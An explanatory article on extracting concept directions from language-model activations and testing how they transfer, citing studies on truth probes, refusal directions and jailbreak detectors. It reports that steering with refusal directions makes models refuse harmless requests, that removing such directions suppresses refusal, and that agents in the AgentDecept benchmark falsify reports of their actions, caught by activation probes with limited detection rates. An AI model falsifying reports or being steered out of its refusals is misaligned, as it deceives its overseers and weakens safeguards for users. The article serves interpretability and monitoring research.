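# How Well Contrastive Concept Directions Carry Over to New Contexts, Languages and Models

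## Concept directions and what it means to reuse one

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal state along which examples that show a concept differ from examples that do not. Researchers have extracted directions for truthfulness, honesty, sentiment, refusal and many other concepts. They run the model on contrasting texts, record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), and compare the two groups. Without retraining the model, they can then score new text for the concept by taking the dot product of its activations with the resulting vector, or push the model's behaviour toward the concept by adding the vector to the activations.

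Every direction comes from a source setting, which consists of one model and a particular set of texts in a certain format and language. Transfer means using the direction in a different setting, the target, without extracting it again. Almost any practical use involves some transfer, because no set of examples covers every kind of text a deployed model will process.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. Each layer in turn computes an update to each token's vector and adds it, so the vector after layer *l* is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to *l* have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions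 in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Within a layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small neural network (the MLP) transforms each token's vector separately.

Each text produces a grid of vectors, one per layer and token, and a direction belongs to a particular position in that grid. Some positions affect the model's output more than others. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) swapped single activations between a true and a false statement in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B and checked whether the model's answer changed. The influential activations were over the word that made the statement true or false, just before the answer, and over the statement's last token and the full stop after it. Many experiments therefore read the last token of a text at a middle layer.

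The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than single coordinates. For the same reason, a vector from one model has no obvious counterpart in another.

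### A direction from two averages

The contrasting examples form the stimulus set. The simplest way to get a direction from them is the difference of means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to find the refusal direction in each of 13 chat models (models trained to follow instructions and hold conversations). They subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each token of the chat template after the instruction. For each model, they kept the vector that controlled refusal best on separate validation prompts.

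Suppose that activations have two dimensions and that a casually worded false statement produces the activation (1, 1). Making the statement true adds (2, 0), and wording it formally adds (4, 4). The stimulus set contains one statement of each kind.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, casual | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| False, formal | (5, 5) | 10 | 0 |
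| True, casual | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| True, formal | (7, 5) | 14 | 2 |

The true statements average (5, 3) and the false ones (3, 3), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly what truth adds. Formality cancels out because half of the statements on each side are formal.

### Reading, steering and trained probes

Reading means scoring activations along a direction to tell whether the concept is present. The third column of the table shows these scores for the difference of means. They are imperfect, since the formal falsehood scores 10 and the casual truth only 6. Formal wording moves the activation partly along the truth direction, and the dot product does not separate that movement from the movement due to truth.

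Steering means adding the direction to the activations to change what the model does. Here, adding the same vector, (2, 0), to the casual falsehood at (1, 1) gives (3, 1), exactly where the casual truth is. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to real chat models, at the layer it came from and across all token positions, the models began to refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

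A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its dot product with a learned vector. The vector is usually learned by logistic regression, which adjusts it until the scores predict the training labels as well as possible. On the four statements above, logistic regression tends toward (1, −1), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Both true statements score 2 and both false ones score 0. The probe classifies better because it cancels out formality, but this makes it worse for steering. The vector (1, −1) equals the truth step (2, 0) minus a quarter of the formality step (4, 4), so adding it makes a statement true but also a little less formal. Marks and Tegmark used a similar scenario to argue that logistic regression can miss the direction a model uses for a concept even when it classifies every statement correctly.

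Experiments on real models support this distinction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) compared several ways of extracting a direction for utility (how desirable a situation is) from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction for reading utility, but strengthening or suppressing that direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did well at both reading utility and changing the model's output.

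In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a family of directions proportional to (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable number. A large λ gives the plain difference of means. A small λ gives a direction that, like (1, −1) above, discounts dimensions along which examples of the same class vary a lot. Values in between give intermediate directions. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was nearer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was. The exact optimum for steering was less stable.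 An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the extraction texts matched the steering texts. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions in closed form, so the result applies to probes trained by logistic regression only by analogy.

Trained probes and contrastive averages sometimes give nearly the same vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average across layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate. Much of the research on transfer tested trained probes, so its findings are more likely to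 hold for contrastive averages when the two vectors are nearly parallel.

### Why anyone expected directions to transfer

The expectation that a concept direction will work in new contexts rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks encode features of their input as directions in activation space. Its best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) puts the idea in a form that applies to any layer. Each feature *i* has its own direction *W*ᵢ, and if the features are present with strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, the activation is the sum *f*₁*W*₁ + *f*₂*W*₂ + … . If truth is one of these features, it adds a multiple of the same vector whether a sentence is about cities or chemistry. A truth direction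 found using sentences about cities should then also work on sentences about chemistry.

Zou and colleagues put this expectation into practice. They paired activations from contrasting prompts, took the differences, and used the axis along which these differences varied most (the first principal component) as a "reading vector". For honesty, they instructed a model to be honest or dishonest about true statements. The vector distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. They then used it as a lie detector in conversations that contained no such instruction. In one, the model played a student who had thrown out the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade. The dishonesty score rose when the model, under added pressure, claimed a B+ instead of its D−. For truthfulness, three small stimulus sets from different sources gave similar accuracy on a benchmark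 of common misconceptions. The evidence for the lie detector was weaker because it came from only a handful of example conversations, and Zou and colleagues left a full evaluation to later work.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) adds theoretical support by proving, within a simplified mathematical model, that learning to predict the next token produces linear representations of concepts. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

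Their survey also shows that the hypothesis gives little reason to expect any particular concept to be a direction. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is compatible with every counterexample, so it cannot predict whether the next feature will be a direction. The result can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish whether a probe can decode a feature from whether the model uses that feature to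 produce its output.

Transfer changes at least one of these terms, usually the dataset or the model, so results from the source may not hold in the target. For example, GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger and more varied one. Reuse also requires that the score along a single direction keep rising and falling with the property, which *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) calls the "fixed-direction assumption".

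### Why a direction may track something else

The formula that makes transfer plausible also shows how it can fail. If an activation is a sum of features, the difference of means is also a sum, in which each feature's direction is multiplied by the gap in that feature's average strength between the two halves of the stimulus set. A feature cancels only if it has the same average strength in both halves, so the vector includes any other features that differ between them along with the intended concept.

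If the stimulus set holds only two of the four invented statements, the formal truth at (7, 5) and the casual falsehood at (1, 1), their difference is (6, 4), which is the truth step plus the whole formality step. This direction separates the source statements well, with scores of 62 for the truth and 10 for the falsehood. But in a target where the truths are casual and the falsehoods formal, the ranking is reversed, because the truth at (3, 1) scores 22 and the falsehood at (5, 5) scores 50. Logistic regression would not help, since it would learn the same direction from these two examples. Steering is also affected, because adding (6, 4) to a casual falsehood makes it formal as well as true.

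Marks and Tegmark describe a realistic version. In plain statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China", a close association between the city and the country goes together with truth. Adding "not" makes the statement false but leaves the association in place. A direction that had picked up association would therefore classify the plain statements well but get the negated ones systematically wrong. When they trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, which can correlate with truth, the probes did worse than chance at classifying truth on some datasets where the likelier statements tend to be false.

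Early detectors showed signs of the same problem. Zou and colleagues found that their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless output, and suggested that this might be because the phrase is strongly associated with immoral acts. Their lie detector also fired on "say that I did better" when the model was discussing a lie but had not told one. Either direction could still score very well on held-out examples from its own stimulus set, because the concept and the features that accompany it still occur together in those examples.

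### The ways a direction can leave its source

A direction may be reused on text about a different subject, say companies instead of cities, or on a different form of sentence, such as a negation instead of a plain statement. The text may also be in another language. The prompt format changes if the question is worded differently or the chat template is different. Late in a conversation, thousands of earlier tokens can influence the activation that the direction scores. A developer may fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), after which the same text produces somewhat different activations. A user may also want to use the direction in another model, whose residual stream can have a different number of dimensions. The user must first translate the vector, which Sadeghi and Becker do by fitting a linear map between the two models' activations on the same neutral text.

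## Testing whether a direction still works in a new setting

Researchers can test whether a direction transfers by scoring labelled examples from the new setting along it and comparing the scores with the labels. They should use the labels only for this comparison. If they also use them to choose the layer, the threshold or the sign of the direction, the test overstates how well the direction would work in a setting without labels.

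### Ranking and decision

A direction can rank examples, scoring those with the concept (the positives) higher than those without it (the negatives). With a threshold, it can also classify examples as positive or negative. A change of setting can make these classifications inaccurate even when the ranking is still correct.

AUROC measures the ranking as the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. It therefore does not depend on any single threshold.

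Suppose positives in the source have a mean score of 2 and negatives a mean score of 0, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 then classifies 84% of a balanced set correctly. The table applies the same threshold to three invented targets.

| Setting | Mean of positives | Mean of negatives | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 84% |
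| Target, both means shifted up by 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.92 | 51% |
| Target, shifted means swapped | 3 | 5 | 0.08 | 49% |
| Target, no signal | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 50% |

Accuracy is about 50% in all three targets, but for different reasons. When both means shift up, nearly every example passes the threshold, and raising the threshold to 4 brings accuracy back to 84%. When the means are swapped, the direction separates the two groups as well as before but with the wrong sign, and reversing it brings AUROC back to 0.92. An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore evidence of inversion. Only an AUROC near 0.5 means the direction no longer ranks the examples. Someone without target labels cannot tell these cases apart from the scores alone, so for them an inverted direction has failed too.

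Inversion also happens in real models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. They labelled the true statements as lies because they went against the user's request. A logistic regression probe trained on these examples reached an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, probably because it had partly learned truth with the sign reversed.

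### Holding out whole datasets

The usual way to test a classifier, on a random held-out part of the data, is a poor test of transfer because the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained logistic regression probes to detect the malicious prompts. With random splits, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and trained on the other 17, the pooled AUROC was 0.912.

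Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. The average also doesn't show how much results differed between datasets. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was between 1 and 25 percentage points lower when the probe was trained without any data from the dataset being tested. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the comparison with 29 datasets and five detector designs, and AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92.

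### The transfer matrix

With several datasets, one can extract a direction from each and test it on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix with one row per source dataset and one column per target dataset. The diagonal shows how well each direction does on held-out examples from its own source.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, built such a matrix for writing style. They had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions in four styles, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and trained logistic regression probes to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The AUROCs below are averages over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all tested on the same 100 held-out questions.

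| Trained on | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Colloquial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.696 |
| Patient | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.640 | 0.702 |
| Clinical note | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| Colloquial | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.730 |

In the first row, the textbook probe loses 0.149 on clinical notes. About two thirds of that loss occurs because the notes, which are terse and full of abbreviations, are harder for all of these probes. Even the probe trained on clinical notes reaches only 0.684 on them. A transferred direction should therefore be compared with the target's own direction, extracted from a similar number of examples.

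A normalised transfer score makes the comparison explicit:

(transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (target's own AUROC − 0.5)

A transferred AUROC of 0.85 against the target's own 0.95 gives 0.35/0.45, or 0.78. A score of 1 means the transferred direction does as well as the target's own, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it is inverted. In the matrix above, the textbook probe scores 0.71 on clinical notes, 0.79 on patient questions and 0.85 on colloquial ones. Studies that move directions between models use similar retention ratios. The score becomes unreliable when the target's own AUROC is close to 0.5. If that AUROC is 0.55, transferred AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.57 give scores of 0.6 and 1.4, even though the difference between the two AUROCs may be noise.

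The same method works across subjects and concepts. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) extends it to 24 datasets and finds that Mahalanobis cosine similarity, a weighted measure of the angle between two probes, closely tracks AUROC.

### Choosing the layer and threshold without target labels

The best layer for the source may not be the best for the target. The matrix above uses the best layer for each source and target pair, chosen with the test labels. With layers chosen this way, the textbook probes lost 0.095 on average in the other three styles. When Mishra and colleagues chose the layer from textbook examples alone, the loss rose to 0.160, which is the relevant figure for someone without target labels. Ying and colleagues likewise chose their layer by how well probes transferred among five types of truth, so their results for those types may be somewhat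 optimistic.

The threshold raises the same problem. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that classified answers best was a predicted probability of 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial questions. These large differences had a smaller effect on accuracy because many of the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1. On colloquial questions, a fixed cutoff of 0.5 gave 63% accuracy, compared with 68% at the best cutoff. Across all four models and styles, the best cutoff improved accuracy by at most 9 percentage points. The best cutoffs were chosen on the test examples themselves, so these gains are upper limits on what adjusting the cutoff would achieve.

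When false alarms are a serious problem, people often set the threshold to limit them, for example so that only 1% of negatives exceed it. In the worked example, this threshold is 2.33 in the source, and 75% of negatives exceed it after the upward shift of 3. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) proposes measuring this effect in detectors of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) by setting the threshold on one collection of harmless prompts and counting false alarms on another. If nearly all text in the target is known to be negative, one can also reset the threshold using unlabelled target scores. This brings the false-alarm rate back to the chosen limit, but it cannot fix scores that rank positives and negatives poorly.

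### What else could produce the same score

Random directions are a useful control because a vector unrelated to the concept can still separate the examples if positives and negatives differ in some obvious way. Drawing many random directions shows how high an AUROC such vectors can reach. Mishra and colleagues ran a related control by training probes on shuffled labels. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but reached 0.622 at the best layer for one model and style. Choosing the best of many layers on a small test set can therefore make noise look like a weak signal.

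Their data also show why a simple surface baseline matters. The language model that rewrote the questions tended to make correct answers longer, so word count alone gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77. Some of the transfer between styles could therefore come from length. Length cannot explain all of it, because the textbook probes reached 0.695 and 0.680 in the two larger models on questions posted by real patients, paired with answers of matched length. They reached only 0.606 and 0.542 in the two smaller models.

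The direction should also be compared with asking the model directly. Mishra and colleagues asked each model whether an answer was medically correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. Averaged over the four styles, the probe was better by 0.05 and 0.04 in the two smaller models, but the two methods were about equal in the larger ones. The model's own answers also lost less when the style changed (0.063, against 0.095 for the probe). If asking works as well as the direction in the new setting, the direction needs some other advantage, such as using less compute or giving a signal before the model has answered.

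### A high AUROC with few detections

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Even in the source of the worked example, where AUROC is 0.92, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms catches only 37% of positives. A detector can also get worse at such a threshold while its AUROC hardly changes. When David and colleagues added about three typing errors to each prompt, AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts caught at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves strict false-alarm limits to future work.

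Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of result in *AgentDecept*. Their benchmark gives AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that may lead them to misreport what they did. A language model compares each agent's report with the record of its actions and labels the report as falsification if the record contradicts an explicit claim in it. Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to detect falsification and tested it on 37 trajectories (complete runs of a task) with falsification and 295 without.

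The probe's AUROC was 0.979. At a threshold set for 1% false alarms on honest turns, it caught 7 of the 37 falsifying trajectories (18.9%). It caught 21 (56.8%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These percentages are rough because there were so few positives. The false-alarm rates also apply to single turns, whereas the detection rates apply to whole trajectories, which averaged 16 turns in the benchmark. If false alarms were independent from turn to turn, a 2% rate would flag about 28% of honest trajectories of that length.

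Zhang and colleagues replayed trajectories from Google's Gemini, which had written the reports, through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations as it processed the text. The result therefore shows that falsification is detectable in the activations of a model reading a report, but not whether a similar direction exists in Gemini while it writes a false one.

### Steering needs its own test

A direction that reads a concept well can still steer badly, as Zou and colleagues found with their logistic regression direction for utility, so a reading test in a new setting does not show whether the direction steers there. Ying and colleagues trained a truth direction on all their domains together, and it classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly in each. But steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a general direction of this kind weakened the model's preference for correct over incorrect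 answers to factual questions, while most directions specific to one domain strengthened it. All of these effects were small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may have done worse because it mixed factual truth with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 40 behaviours from multiple-choice questions, then added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they recorded how much higher the model scored the answer that showed the behaviour than the other answer. The slope of a line fitted to these values is the vector's steerability. To measure transfer, they divided the transferred vector's slope by the slope of the vector extracted in the target setting. They left out cases where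 the target vector's slope was below 0.25, since the ratio would then be mostly noise. An average slope can also mislead, because for several behaviours steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way, even when the vector came from the same kind of prompt.

Tan and colleagues used the model's raw answer scores instead of counting its choices, which helps to avoid ceiling effects, where a measure is too close to its maximum to show differences. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests, the target's own refusal vector raises the log-odds of refusal by 8, and a transferred vector raises them by 4. The refusal rate becomes 99.97% with the first vector and 98.2% with the second, so the transferred vector seems almost as good although it has half the effect. At a quarter of the strength, the difference is clear: if the effect shrinks in proportion, the rates are 88% and 73%. If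 the model already refuses nearly everything, even a useless vector will appear to work. Behavioural tests should therefore include weak steering and prompts where the unsteered model doesn't already show the desired behaviour.

Steerability measures only the intended behaviour, but a vector that produces it may also make the model worse at everything else. One can test for such side effects by running the steered model on unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles, and measuring how much worse it predicts the next token. The fairest comparison between the transferred vector and the target's own vector uses strengths at which both change the intended behaviour equally. If the transferred vector needs twice the strength, its side effects should be measured at that doubled strength. Random vectors of the same length show how much of the damage any disturbance of that size would cause.

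## Choosing the examples: one concept, several directions

Two stimulus sets for the same concept often give different vectors, even in the same model and at the same layer and token. One possible reason is sampling noise, since each set contains only a few of the texts that could show the concept. The sets may also have different confounds, which are features other than the concept that also differ between the positive and negative examples. Or the concept itself may have several components. For example, refusing to help with a burglary and declining to transcribe a recording the model cannot hear are both refusals, but they may depend on different features.

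The cosine similarity between the vectors cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the vectors are *s* + *a* and *s* + *b*, where *s*, *a* and *b* are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine is then 0.5, whatever *a* and *b* represent. If they are noise, a larger stimulus set will shrink them. If they are confounds, better-matched examples will remove them. If they are real components of the concept, they will remain after both changes, and the user must decide which ones to include in the direction.

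### Sampling noise

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured sampling noise for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as warmth and coldness. Two language models wrote 1,000 short stories for each side of every pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story has a counterpart that shows the opposite concept with the same characters and setting. To compute a pair's direction, they averaged activations over the tokens of each story, then took the difference between the means of the two sides.

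For the split-half test, they divided each pair's stories into two halves, each with 500 stories per side, and extracted a vector from each half. The median cosine between the two vectors was 0.994 to 0.995 in the three models tested, which had 8 to 9 billion parameters. They then checked whether noise could account for the small differences between neighbouring concepts. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the warmth and empathy directions have a cosine of 0.943. For each concept, they divided the sine of the angle to its nearest neighbour by the sine of the angle that noise alone would produce. This separation-to-noise ratio exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models, so even close neighbours are distinct directions at this sample size. But the test cannot detect confounds, because a confound present in both halves is as reproducible as the concept.

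Vectors from smaller sets are much noisier. With eight stories per side, two vectors for the same concept had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, although the vectors still separated held-out stories with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 and the AUROC was at least 0.985. A vector can therefore detect a concept well even when there are too few stories to determine its direction precisely.

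These figures fit a simple rule. With *n* examples per side, the squared length of the noise in a difference of means is proportional to 1/*n*, so two independent vectors for the same concept have a cosine of about

*r* = 1 / (1 + *k*/*n*)

where *k* is the squared length of the noise at one example per side, divided by the squared length of the true difference. The results for 8 and 128 stories both imply a *k* of about 11. In those tests, Scherbakov and colleagues sampled the two sides separately. In the split-half test, they kept each story with its counterpart, and the cosines imply a *k* of about 2.8. By this estimate, matched stories give as stable a direction as four times as many unmatched ones.

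Noise also lowers the cosine between vectors from different stimulus sets. The observed cosine is roughly the noise-free cosine multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the cosines between vectors from repeated samples of each set. If both are 0.43, as with eight stories, an observed cosine of 0.40 implies a noise-free cosine of about 0.93, so the two sets may have nearly the same underlying direction. If both are 0.98, the noise-free cosine is about 0.41, so noise cannot explain the low observed value.

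### Eleven refusal directions

Refusal shows how far apart reproducible directions for one concept can be. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted 11 directions from prompts that a model should decline for different reasons. Some prompts were harmful or against content policy, including requests for hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice the model is not qualified to give. Others asked for something the model could not do, treated it as a human being, or were too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. One set came from XSTest, a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Each direction was the difference of means between 32 prompts of one kind and 32 benign prompts.

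In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The table gives the cosines for five of the directions.

| | General harm | Crime | Hate speech | Incomplete | Unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General harm | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Crime | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
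| Incomplete | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Unsupported | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

A clustering algorithm sorted the 11 directions into a group of seven for safety and content policy and a group of four for requests that are unclear, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human.

Sampling noise explains little of this, because directions from repeated samples of 32 prompts per class had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 within a category. Some of these figures are a little too high, since two samples of 32 from the 50 available hate-speech prompts must share at least 14. But that effect is far too small to account for the gap between 0.96 and the values in the table.

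Confounds are harder to rule out. Topic is probably not the main one, since every category covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11. The source of the prompts may matter more, because for nine of the directions, the prompts to decline came from one dataset and the benign prompts from another, WildGuardMix. Any difference in style between the datasets therefore became part of the direction. The cosines are consistent with this. The safety direction from the CoCoNot dataset has a cosine of 0.72 with CoCoNot's direction for indeterminate requests, whereas the general harm direction, whose prompts all came from WildGuardMix, has a cosine of only 0.31 with it.

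Harm is also confounded with refusal, because the usual contrast sets harmful prompts that the model refuses against harmless ones that it answers. Joad and colleagues also extracted a direction from harmless prompts alone, subtracting those the model answered from those it wrongly refused. This direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one. The usual refusal direction may therefore represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests more than the difference between refusing and answering.

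### Different directions with similar effects

When Joad and colleagues added each direction to Gemma's activations, the model refused more prompts, both harmful and benign, as the strength increased. At the highest strength, all 11 directions made it refuse roughly 90% or more of both. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, so this agreement is weak evidence that the directions are equivalent, and lower strengths are more informative. The table shows the percentages of harmful and benign prompts that Gemma refused.

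| Direction | Strength 30: harmful / benign | Strength 60: harmful / benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |
| Treating the model as human | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| General harm | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 |
| Help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |

The directions need different strengths, but they give nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing benign ones. The crime direction at strength 30 and the direction for treating the model as human at strength 60 both made Gemma refuse 66% of benign prompts, and 98% and 100% of harmful ones, respectively. The cosine between these two directions is only 0.41. The comparison is not very sensitive, because Gemma already refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts at strength 10.

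The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen-7B-Chat. With it, the model refused 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of benign ones, while each of the other ten directions brought both figures to at least 90% at the same strength.

The directions differed more in the style of refusal. A language model sorted the steered replies by the reason given for refusing. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported requests and for treating the model as human always produced refusals that cited the model's limitations. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for unsupported requests replied that it was only a text-based AI without a body. The direction for incomplete requests mostly made Gemma reply that it did not understand (76%), while the safety directions mostly made it object that the request was harmful, illegal or unethical. The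 styles were less distinct in Llama-3-8B. There, the directions for indeterminate requests and for treating the model as human produced safety refusals more often than any other type, but in only 48% of replies.

Joad and colleagues tested whether they could change this style while keeping the topic fixed. They rewrote the 32 prompts used to extract a direction so that they invited a different kind of refusal, then extracted the direction again. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's capabilities, refusals citing such limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, and three rewrites that turned other prompts into safety requests shifted only 4 to 7 refusals each. These results show that topic alone does not determine the style, but they give limited support to the conclusion that the directions mainly track the reason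 for refusing.

### A shared core and specialised features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why such different vectors have similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is inactive on most texts. For every category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered.

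Adding the average direction of the top ten latents raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, much as the original directions did. Random sets of latents had far weaker effects. Out of 16,384 latents, any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000, depending on the layer. Other latents ranked highly in only one or a few categories, such as latents active on requests to transcribe audio or to write threats.

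In this account, each refusal direction is a different weighted sum of latents. A shared core makes the model refuse, and specialised latents shape how it does so. Two directions *s* + *a* and *s* + *b*, where *s* is the shared core and *a* and *b* are the specialised parts, will have a low cosine but a similar effect on the refusal rate, because only *s* affects it. The steering result supports this account better than the overlap does, since a list of 1,000 latents probably includes many that barely distinguish refused from answered prompts. Joad and colleagues' count of 878 to 893 latents common to all 11 lists cannot be right, because at every layer some pairs of lists share fewer than 800.

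Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) proposed a related structure in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. According to Joad and colleagues' summary, several independent directions can mediate refusal, and together they form a "concept cone". A cone contains every weighted sum of its basic directions in which no weight is negative. If all the vectors in a cone induce refusal, two stimulus sets can give vectors that both induce refusal despite being at a wide angle to each other.

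Removing a direction gives less uniform results than adding one. Projecting out a single category's direction usually leaves most refusals in place, while projecting out a direction built from a mixture of categories eliminates far more of them. Directions that cause refusal equally well when added may therefore differ in how well removing them prevents it.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

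Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, controlled the examples more tightly. They studied ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm as reasons for a model to withhold an answer, with 64 pairs of prompts for each. The prompts in each pair share a template. In one ambiguity pair, the first prompt asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and the second specifies the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, they replaced the name of something real with an invented name, and for harm, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one.

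In Qwen3-4B, at the layers where steering worked best, the difference-of-means directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine of 0.16, those for missing knowledge and harm had a cosine of 0.19, and those for ambiguity and harm had a cosine of 0.09. These values are low but well above chance, because random vectors in a space of 2,560 dimensions have cosines within about 0.02 of zero.

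Steering with either the missing-knowledge direction or the harm direction changed how often the model abstained in all three cases: missing knowledge, harm and ambiguity. In one example, subtracting the harm direction led the model to name an actress for a film character that does not exist. The ambiguity direction affected abstention for missing knowledge but not for harm. The harm direction therefore affects ambiguity but not the reverse, which cosine similarity cannot capture because it is symmetric.

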